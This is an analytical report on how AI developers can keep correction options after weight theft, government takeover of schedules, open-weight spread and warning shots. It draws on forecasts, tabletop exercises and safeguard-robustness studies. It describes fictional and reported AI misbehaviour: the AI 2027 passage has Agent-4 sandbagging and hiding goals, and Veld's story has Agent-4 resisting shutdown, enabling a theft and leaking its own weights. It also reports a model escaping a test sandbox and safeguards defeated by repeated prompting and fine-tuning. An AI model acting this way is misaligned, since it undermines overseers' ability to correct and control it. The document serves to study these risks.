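theft of the weights → shorter lead → government takes charge → shorter stages → a flaw reaches users

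| Link | Why one event makes the next more likely | What could break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Theft to shorter lead | The thief has an equal model the same day | Limits on outgoing data, which give guards time to stop the copying |
| Shorter lead to government control | Officials fear that a rival state will win | A good estimate of how little the thief can do without enough chips |
| Government control to shorter stages | Officials set deadlines and can overrule the company | An order that leaves the other stages running |
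| Shorter stages to a flaw in use | Fewer people look for flaws, and for less time | Keeping the previous model installed, so that users can switch back |

Suppose a theft, a government takeover of the schedule and a decision to shorten the stages each have a 10% chance, a number invented for this example. If they were independent, all three would happen together 1 time in 1,000. But suppose a theft raises the chance of a takeover to 50%, and a takeover raises the chance of shorter stages to 50%. All three would then happen together 1 time in 40, which is 25 times as often. If the company could bring the chance of shorter stages after a takeover back down to 10%, all three would happen together 1 time in 200.

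Nobody has measured the real links between shocks in these chains. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that wars not fought between great powers make armed forces more likely to use AI systems that are hard to control, in places where people struggle to notice and repair mistakes. The paper calls this the most speculative of its three hypotheses because there is little direct evidence for it.

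Government involvement could also lengthen the stages. According to Fortune (2026), people at the leading companies wanted the government to step in after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They hoped for neutral rules that would bind every company at once and let outsiders verify that a slowdown was real. Officials would probably slow a company down if they feared its model more than they feared a rival, and speed it up otherwise.

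### The chain in AI 2027

The most detailed public story of such a chain is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players talk through an imagined crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. The leading company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are fictional. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026.

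In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 that triples the speed of its research on algorithms. The safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped, so the company doesn't release it. In February OpenBrain shows the model to the government, and the President adds security requirements to the company's defense contract. The requirements come too late to stop Chinese agents, who use an insider's credentials to copy the weights in pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, so OpenBrain knows about the theft.

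The government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The President also authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. By May, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance, and the company sidelines or fires people who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they will talk to the press. The simple chain above leaves out this link, in which a theft leads to tighter security, which removes some of the people most likely to report a flaw.

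Meanwhile, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. One lets a model reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, so it can think for longer, but researchers can't simply read its reasoning. The other uses extra computing power to get better answers from a model, trains a new model to give those answers directly, and repeats the process. Fear of China gives everyone a reason to use these breakthroughs immediately, though the theft doesn't cause them. By September, a model called Agent-4 is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

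Agent-4 has goals of its own and hides them. Its monitors discover that adding random noise to its calculations makes it better at some alignment research, as though it had been trying to do the work badly. Tools that examine its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover during unrelated tasks. The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

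A whistleblower then leaks the safety team's memo, and the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. *AI 2027* has two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. The company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down.

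At the time of the vote, OpenBrain still has Agent-3 and could apparently return to it. The decision would have been reversed if two members had changed their minds. Reversible deployment fails in the race ending because too few people are willing to use it, mainly because of a rival that caught up partly by theft.

A two-month lead would be just long enough for the example company's 8-week repair. But at Agent-4's speed, pausing it for eight weeks would mean giving up about eight years of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace. The slack formula only counts weeks, so it understates how large a sacrifice a pause would seem to that committee.

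The *AI 2027* scenario doesn't recommend either of its endings. In July 2026 some of its writers published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which their organization, the AI Futures Project, describes as the least bad plan it knows of. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. A government with a short lead would then have less reason to rush, because its officials could check that the rival had slowed down. Diplomats in *AI 2027* discuss such a treaty too, but the American government prefers to extend its lead.

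### One theft or several

DeepCent steals the weights of only one model. In an online discussion after publication, one author said this had been a toss-up. They settled on one theft because OpenBrain could quickly make a second theft much slower, and because China was already close enough to gain little from it. Agent-3 takes up about ten terabytes, and once OpenBrain closes its fastest outside connections, copying it would take more than three months.

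A researcher who had commented on a draft replied that China would probably have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well. Models may turn out smaller than the authors assumed, and thieves may find better ways to compress them. If a thief needed to copy only one terabyte instead of ten, copying would take about nine days instead of three months. The author also said they had assumed that sabotage by the two sides would roughly cancel out, and that different assumptions could have slowed both projects a lot.

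*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) is a follow-up that changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Most of the other differences follow from these two changes.

One of the competitors, NeuroMorph, sells a model that a hospital network uses to update its medication dispensers' software. To make the software faster, the model removes a safety check, although it has identified the risk of overdoses, and four patients die. NeuroMorph immediately withdraws the model, raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%, and trains a safer successor. But the company can't rule out that the new model has only become better at hiding its faults, and it starts using it internally anyway because OpenBrain is pulling ahead. NeuroMorph can still withdraw and retrain its models,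 but competition leaves it no time to check whether the retraining worked.

Agent-4, which handles much of OpenBrain's security, expects the company to shut it down, so it lets the next Chinese theft succeed and hides the evidence. The President later orders OpenBrain to stop every copy of Agent-4. OpenBrain complies, but DeepCent has been running another copy for weeks. That copy spreads to other computers, and in November Agent-4 publishes its own weights. The simple chain starts with a theft and ends with a flaw in use, but in Veld's story the flaw causes the theft, so a company that already suspects its model shouldn't let that model guard its own weights.

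### How events have compared with the forecast

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario they had co-written. They found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. For a correction plan, a bigger error was that the scenario put OpenBrain's competitors 3 to 9 months behind, when the real gap between the top American companies was more like 0 to 2 months. Veld's story looks more realistic on this point, and it leaves even less time for corrections.

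The authors have since moved their forecasts closer to the scenario again. They define an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The scenario reaches a similar milestone in March 2027. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly and felt somewhat more confident in them.

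In the scenario, AI also makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate covers more than software research, so the two figures can't be compared exactly, but it suggests that the scenario was no longer far ahead of actual progress.

The politics have differed more from *AI 2027*, in which the government adds restrictions to its contract with the developer. In the real dispute of 2026, the Pentagon tried to remove restrictions that a developer had put in.

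### Exercises with players

A written scenario contains only the decisions its writer thought of, but participants in an exercise make their own and may do something the designer didn't expect.

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about an AI race, players run states such as the United States and China and developers such as Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games played over four years. Races often made the simulated world less stable, and players frequently reached international agreements that proved fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These are the facilitators' own impressions, so they may reflect what the facilitators were looking for.

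RAND runs shorter exercises, which last two hours. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reports that by October 2025 it had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. That works out to about 13 players per session. They usually play the senior officials who advise the US president. A facilitator presents a crisis, the group discusses what to do, and a second turn makes the situation worse. Players don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups.

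*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which China starts a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has already built AGI and asks for government support. Players who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. This supports the link between fear of losing a race and relaxed checks, although the players were discussing government procedures rather than a company's tests. It also suggests that officials' beliefs about AGI may lead them to hurry, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

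*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in the game, investigators find that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it. Players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. A wrong guess could start the next shock, for example if the government attacked China for something an escaped model had done. Players also noticed that the owners of the affected networks would have information the government needed, and that nobody had a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down.

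RAND has also tested other kinds of crisis. In *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), players faced a pandemic after the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France acted as Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

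| Exercise | Sessions | Players |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Teams acting as states and AI developers |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | People acting as US security officials |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 10 to 16 per session, acting as US security officials |
| Viral Uplift (the pandemic) | 10 | 119 in all, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts |
| European cyber crisis | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials per session, acting as Cabinet members |

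In *Responding to the Unknown*, the Institute for Security and Technology describes an exercise it built around several linked shocks. Players first received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference followed, then weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese AGI. The players had to respond without knowing whether the original report was true.

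### What an exercise can and can't show

Exercises often reveal dependencies that a written plan leaves out. A plan may require the company to warn the government after a theft, but the players may soon find that nobody has the right phone number. Exercises can also expose confusion about authority. If two people each think they have the authority to stop a release, they will probably discover the problem as soon as they disagree.

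Exercises can't show how likely a shock is, because the designer decides that it happens. All four Robot Insurgency groups faced a cyberattack, but that isn't evidence of how likely one is. The players' choices are also weak evidence of what people usually do. If half of all such groups would choose a certain response, all four groups would still choose it 1 time in 16. Players also know that nobody will lose a job or a war, which may make them bolder or more careful.

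The designer's assumptions can determine much of a scenario exercise's result in advance. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one developer dominates. In one scenario, a company gambles on an enormous training run. In one of its two endings, the run yields only modest gains, and AI becomes a useful tool that spreads slowly.

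In the other ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the training run succeeds. Rivals hire the company's researchers and learn its secrets, and four months later another company publishes the weights of a model about as good. That second company makes the safeguards hard to remove and holds back the software that turns the model into a reliable agent. Volunteers write their own software, and in December a group of researchers removes the safeguards without making the model any worse. A wave of automated hacking follows. Each step is plausible, but they all depend on the assumption that the training run succeeds. A reader can still learn a lot from the order of the steps, such as that the safeguards delayed the hacking and that governments didn't use the extra time.

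A company could cheaply run hundreds of sessions by having AI models play the roles. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of AI models in simulated nuclear crises, gives reasons for caution. GPT tended towards wishful thinking while Gemini schemed, so hundreds of sessions with one model might mostly measure that model's character. The framing of the scenario also affected how the models behaved.

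### A half-day exercise on the example plan

The example company could test its plan in about four hours with ten people. Eight play the chief executive, the safety lead, the safety lead's deputy, the head of security, the engineer who can restore the previous model, a director the chief executive can't dismiss, a government official and a vetted partner. The other two are a facilitator and a note-taker. People who hold these jobs should play themselves where possible, because the exercise tests whether they know what they are allowed to do.

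The facilitator spends 20 minutes explaining the plan and then runs three turns of 45 minutes each. With a 15-minute break and an hour of discussion at the end, the exercise takes 3 hours and 50 minutes. At the start of each turn, the facilitator tells each player only what someone in their role would know. For example, the partner may have seen something odd that the chief executive hasn't heard about.

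| Event | What happens | Decisions to record | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 10 | An intruder has reached the servers that hold the weights. Nobody knows who it was or whether they copied anything. | Whether to assume a theft, who tells the government, and whether partners still get access | Nobody knows who may cut the connections, or the group spends the whole turn arguing about who did it |
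| Week 12 | Officials believe a foreign state has the model. They order the company to put its own copy on military networks and suggest ending the partner stage. | Which stages continue, who may negotiate, and whether the armed forces keep the previous model | The company gives up a stage that officials only suggested ending, or nobody asks how the armed forces will report flaws |
| Week 14 | A partner reports that the model deletes backups when it runs short of disk space. Nobody can reach the safety lead. | Who stops which copies, who warns the armed forces, and who orders the repair | Two people give conflicting orders, or everyone waits for someone else |

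The note-taker writes down who made each decision, when, what that person knew and which rule gave them the authority. An entry like "We decided to pause" isn't enough. If the group can't say who gave an order, the participant playing the engineer should refuse to carry it out, as a real engineer might.

The facilitator should deliver the week-14 report only if the players kept the partner stage. If they ended it in week 12, no partner is left to find the flaw, so the facilitator tells them that everything looks fine, and they learn about the flaw in the final discussion. This may annoy them, but it shows what they lost better than an explanation would.

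If the players kept the partner stage, the company can have a repaired model in week 22. Armed forces that kept the previous model can switch back to it in week 14, after two weeks with the flaw. Those that didn't keep it may use the flawed model for ten weeks. The players can then go back to the chain and mark the links they broke, those they could have broken and those they strengthened.

The company should repeat the exercise with different events so that people don't just memorize the answers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists six ways an AI crisis can vary, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the user has permission, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Choosing three of the six, with two settings each, gives eight versions of the exercise.

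At least one version of the exercise should start with a false alarm. In this version, the company learns in week 13 that the intruder in week 10 was a contractor who had logged in from the wrong computer. If it has already agreed to end the partner stage by then, it has shortened its tests in response to a theft that didn't happen.

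## What can still be corrected once the weights have spread

The players in that exercise can repair the company's own model, but not a copy that an intruder took. The company can no longer monitor how that copy is used, update its safeguards, control who has access to it or withdraw it. AISI warns that these four abilities disappear for good once weights are public.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o after an update made the model flatter users, but it can't take back gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If a flaw in such a model took three days to recognize, as the flattery did, people could download the model about 300,000 times before then at that rate. Many of those downloads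 would be repeats, but anyone with one copy could make more.

Some users want this permanence. AISI counts it as a benefit that nobody can change or discontinue an open model that someone has built on. Criminals would also see this as a benefit, as would an army that worries about its supplier switching off its AI.

If someone posts the example company's weights online, including the flaw that deletes backups, the developer can still publish a repaired version. Most honest users who hear about the repair will install it, because they don't want to lose their backups. Someone who uses the model to break into networks won't install a version that refuses to help, so stopping them takes measures that work without their cooperation.

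### Safeguards inside the model

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training gives an open model little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive tasks for British and American government testers either.

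Researchers have tried to train refusals that survive later alteration. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open models, five of which had such defenses. It used nine attacks, with 40 settings for each, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. At least one attack worked on every model, leaving all 21 above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. Most of the models were small. The study also looked for the worst case, so a less skilled attacker might do less damage. But attackers can make as many attempts as they like, because nobody is watching.

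These defenses may fail because later training mostly hides what a model knows, so a little more training brings it back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore tried not teaching the dangerous material at all. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, removing documents about certain biology topics that were fairly harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. A program searched every document for listed terms and, if it found at least two, either removed the document or passed it to a small AI model that judged what it was about. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

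The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier defenses had failed within several hundred steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, so computing power wouldn't stop anyone from training longer. Suitable text is harder to get. The dataset used in the attack, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that producing text about real weapons would require rarer expertise.

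Filtering has a serious gap, though. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model could use it. Another defense, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, helped with this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. A person who already has the right document may need less help from the model, but an agent that can search for documents by itself is more worrying.

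Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for attitudes, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model needs particular facts to make a weapon, and few documents contain them, but it can pick up an attitude from almost anything. Results vary even for knowledge, and Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering didn't work on gpt-oss.

Hacking is a harder case than biology, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But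 the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's improvement over it. A rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%, so the cuts can't have kept much hacking ability from the public.

A company has to filter its data before training, so it is too late for the example company to start when it discovers in week 10 that a thief has its weights. A closed developer that filtered from the beginning could still serve customers who need the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping it in a separate database that only trusted users' models can access. A thief who took only the weights would get a model without that knowledge.

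### How many chips a copy needs

Whoever has the weights still needs computers to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. A data-center chip such as Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes ten chips. The model also needs some memory for the text it is working on.

| Model | Memory for the weights at 4 bits each | 141-gigabyte chips | 24-gigabyte gaming cards |
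|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion weights) | 1,400 gigabytes | 10 | 59 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (320 billion) | 160 gigabytes | 2 | 7 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' models (6.9 billion) | 3.5 gigabytes | 1 | 1 |

Fifty-nine gaming cards are awkward to connect, but some developers have reportedly run Kimi K3 on clusters of consumer hardware, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

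Chip controls can make it harder to train a stolen model's successor or to run the model on a large scale. Governments can't realistically keep ten chips away from everyone who might misuse them, and Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, considers export controls useless against someone who stacks eight chips in a basement. Controls are much more realistic for the huge clusters that companies use to train leading models, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips. A state that wanted a thousand installations of a model like Kimi K3 to do research around the clock would need at least 10,000 chips, a purchase large enough that other governments might notice it.

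Renting ten chips at $3 an hour each costs a criminal $720 a day. A cloud company can check who its customers are, much as a bank does, and cut off anyone it catches using a stolen model. It has a good chance of noticing a stranger who wants 10,000 chips, but little reason to question a small business that wants ten. It also can't easily tell whether that business is using the chips to answer its customers' emails or to break into their accounts. Some providers won't check who their customers are, and a criminal may hijack someone else's account.

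The bigger problem is that running a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from no more than a year earlier. If a model a tenth the size of Kimi K3 had the same abilities, it would need one or two chips instead of ten. Existing models already differ greatly in price. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company cost about $85 with a closed Anthropic model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

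Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first inspectors would only have to watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that even real nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and those controls had a physical bottleneck. The International Center for Law & Economics concludes that defenders' ability to harden their systems matters more than adversaries' access to computing power. That seems right for a single cyberattack but is less convincing for a state that wants to automate its AI research, because doing so takes a lot of chips at once.

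### Hosting platforms and the law

A platform such as Hugging Face can stop offering a dangerous model, which keeps it from people who don't look very hard. Private copies remain, as they did after the LLaMA leak, and their owners can upload them elsewhere under another name. The platform would also have to find altered versions of the model. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. They want better methods for tracing how models descend from one another, which would at least show a platform what to remove.

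Many people use open models through companies that host them on their own servers. These companies can monitor their customers, update their filters and withdraw the model, just as a closed developer can, but they may not do so. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack web browsers. They described the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards interfered.

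A developer has some influence over these hosts through its license, though a thief would ignore it. Under Kimi K3's license, companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that agreement could in principle require them to install repairs. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 Flash's license allows almost any use. That means its developer has given up this influence.

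Governments can control companies more easily than copies of model weights. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the United States had temporarily imposed export controls on two closed Anthropic models and told OpenAI to limit a release to trusted partners. Officials were also discussing how to make open models less appealing. Such orders can delay the next release, but they don't affect copies that people already have, and the strongest open models come from China. Governments can still require large hosts in their own countries to monitor customers and prosecute people who use models to commit crimes.

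### The adaptation buffer

If a dangerous AI capability is going to spread anyway, it helps to ask how much people can prepare first. Toner calls the time available to prepare the adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have the capability and ends when the capability is widely available. People can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread or by forecasting the capability earlier.

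Suppose the example company learns from its four weeks of laboratory tests that its new model is very good at breaking into networks, and it warns defenders at once. If an equally capable open model arrives in week 25, the defenders have 21 weeks to prepare. A hospital that needs 12 weeks to replace its weakest systems can finish with nine weeks to spare. If a thief takes the weights in week 10, the hospital has only 6 weeks before the thief could attack, and the replacement work will be half finished.

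*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what people could do with this time. Societal adaptation means reducing the harm from an AI capability that has already spread. Defenders can act at three points, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defense and remedy. In the hospital's case, police in different countries can cooperate so that fewer criminals dare to attack. The hospital can fix its software so that attacks fail. It can also keep backup power and practise restoring its records, so that a successful attack does less damage.

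Biology offers similar opportunities. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for a dangerous sequence. Governments can also stockpile protective equipment, pay for vaccines that work against many viruses, and watch for new outbreaks. These measures don't depend on which model gave the advice, or on whether anyone used a model. Unlike a second filter, they are independent of the developer's safeguards, so a leak of the weights can't disable them. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts of this kind as "uneven and largely untested".

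### Attackers read security fixes too

Cybersecurity is the best test of the buffer so far, because defenders got early access to a strong model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in Firefox. One Firefox release included fixes for 271 of them, while an older Anthropic model had led to 22 such fixes in an earlier release.

When someone finds a software flaw, others have to fix it, and every user then has to install the fix. In June 2026, notable organizations published about 1,550 serious flaws, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI.

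Attackers can also use a published fix to learn where the flaw was. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model found ways to attack all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power, although the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments. The model had up to 48 hours, and the fastest attack took 12 hours to develop. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview could also turn fixes into attacks, so anyone could now use an ability that had recently required a restricted closed model.

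Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. If Mozilla publishes a fix the day after an update, users may wait six days for it, while an attacker with an open model needs only one or two to work out an attack from the published fix. Releasing updates twice a week would cut the longest wait to three or four days. Mozilla could also keep each fix private until it is ready to send, so attackers would have no head start. The fix still has to be installed, however, and a hospital scanner may not do this automatically as a browser does.

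The result shows that early access isn't enough if the fixes reach users slowly, but not that attackers are winning. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about $100,000 on them, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defense.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, takes a calmer view. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had become an open model in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release little seemed to have changed. A wave of serious flaws that people called "Black October" followed. Lambert largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and points out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps that must go right for an attacker.

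Lambert's evidence is encouraging, but it comes from September, when defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for months to find flaws in critical software. If the model had leaked in April, attackers would have had the same tool while those flaws were still there. September may therefore have been quiet because defenders had a head start, not because they didn't need one.

### How open weights can help

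Open weights also help people find and correct mistakes, since some safety research requires direct access to a model's weights. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could look for weaknesses in the method.

Defenders use open models as well. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to analyze roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. It used GLM-5.2, an open model, to decode material that the intruders had encrypted. ORF Middle East explains that a victim can run such a model on its own machines, without sending sensitive evidence elsewhere. It argues that governments should want models with these skills to be widely available because nobody can predict the next target.

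The argument that open weights help defenders is strong for organizations that closed developers would never think to invite into an early-access program. But a developer can give defenders a model before releasing it to everyone. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai used its two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights to give selected security partners access first. Two weeks is enough time to fix a browser, but fixing a power grid takes longer.

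The benefits also depend on how the weights spread. If a developer publishes them, thousands of researchers can look for flaws and warn other users, though they can't repair everyone else's copy. If a state steals the weights and keeps them secret, the developer also loses control, but only the state can study the stolen copy.

### A misaligned model that spreads

So far the danger has come mostly from people who misuse a model. Toner says the case for adaptation buffers doesn't cover the risk of losing control of AI itself. People have long experience with the misuse of new tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than they are.

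During a British cybersecurity test, the open model Kimi K3 used a mistake in the setup of its closed test environment to reach the internet, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Constantin adds that it was looking for the answers to the test. It did no direct harm, and looking up answers is very different from trying to take over. The weights were already public when the incident became known, so Moonshot could train the habit out of a later model but not out of the copies people already had.

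Several of the defenses against misuse would be weaker against a capable model with harmful goals of its own. The threat of prison wouldn't deter it. Filtering training data removes knowledge but not attitudes, so it probably wouldn't remove a harmful goal. Screening DNA orders stops an amateur who knows one supplier, but a patient model could try every supplier until it found one that didn't check. Defensive AI may even have the same flaw as the attacker. If a hospital's security software runs on the same open model, that flaw could make both misbehave, which would be another common-mode failure.

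Bernardi and colleagues suggest measures for a slower loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient. Governments can limit automation where mistakes are very costly, require a person to approve important decisions, and remove an AI system that decides badly. These measures rely on people still having the power to remove the system.

Copies of a large model are also easier to find because they need many chips to run. A model that takes up 1.4 terabytes is too large for an office laptop. It needs at least ten large chips, and whoever pays for them may notice that they are busy. This protection is strongest for the largest models and weakens as smaller ones become more capable.

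Most people who run a flawed model would want to stop it if they knew about the flaw. Suppose 10,000 organizations run the same open model, and 99% of them replace it after a warning, leaving a hundred copies. If the flaw is that the model deletes backups, the warning has prevented nearly all of the harm. But a hundred copies may be enough for the model to spread again if it tries to copy itself to other computers and is capable of doing so.

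## Judging whether a shock will add correction options

Every shock so far has taken time or control away from the example company, but some events might do the opposite. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming but survivable event that reveals a larger danger. People may respond to one by creating a regulator, agreeing to a pause, or making companies report their accidents. People disagree about whether someone writing a correction plan should count on such help.

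### Two views of warning shots

The hopeful view is that a shock makes new rules easier to pass. *Preparing for a warning shot* observes that officials find it hard to justify rules against a danger nobody has seen. After an accident, campaigners can ask officials to respond to a failure that has already happened rather than trust a forecast, and many more people will support that.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a mild example. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and made AI's abilities obvious to politicians. The Option Space's *When have warning shots led to international...*, a comparison of historical crises, notes that several countries then set up AI safety institutes. The British one, now the UK AI Security Institute, later measured how far open models lag in hacking, which is information a correction plan needs. But governments signed no binding agreement.

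Nate Soares, lead author of the paper that defined corrigibility, expects much less. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022), he treats COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. Even after the pandemic, governments didn't ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Soares thinks a ban should have been far easier than restraining AI, because only a few researchers want the work to continue, while AI has enormous economic interests behind it. Anyone who expects governments to behave better after an AI accident therefore has to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence next time.

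Readers of the essay replied that COVID-19 is only one case. Governments acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they took the Y2K bug (a fault in how old software handled dates) seriously before it could do much harm. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so matching past successes wouldn't be enough.

Another reader suggested that a warning shot might change AI companies even if governments did nothing. A prediction market linked in the same discussion put the chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028 at only 7%. That now looks too low. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the heads of three leading companies publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry should improve its models more slowly. But the break-in may not have been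 their reason, and the companies may not actually slow down.

The Real AI newsletter's *Warning shots* argues that people don't need a catastrophe to take AI seriously. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one, and politicians who realize that AI threatens their own lives may treat it like a possible war. The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because the American government responded to what it understood about nuclear weapons by starting the Manhattan Project to build them.

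### Why fear may not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the pessimists a mathematical argument. In its model, two states compete in a winner-take-all race to deploy AGI. V is the value of a system that works as intended, p is the chance that it does, I is the cost of building it, and D is the loss each state would suffer in a disaster.

payoff for going first = pV − (1 − p)D − I

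payoff for letting the rival go first = −(1 − p)D

A disaster would hurt both states equally, whoever caused it. The term with D is therefore the same in both lines and disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

advantage of going first = pV − I

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100, I is 10 and p is 50%.

| | Disaster costs each state 60 | Disaster costs each state 200 |
|---|---|---|
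| Payoff for going first | 10 | −60 |
| Payoff for letting the rival go first | −30 | −100 |
| Advantage of going first | 40 | 40 |

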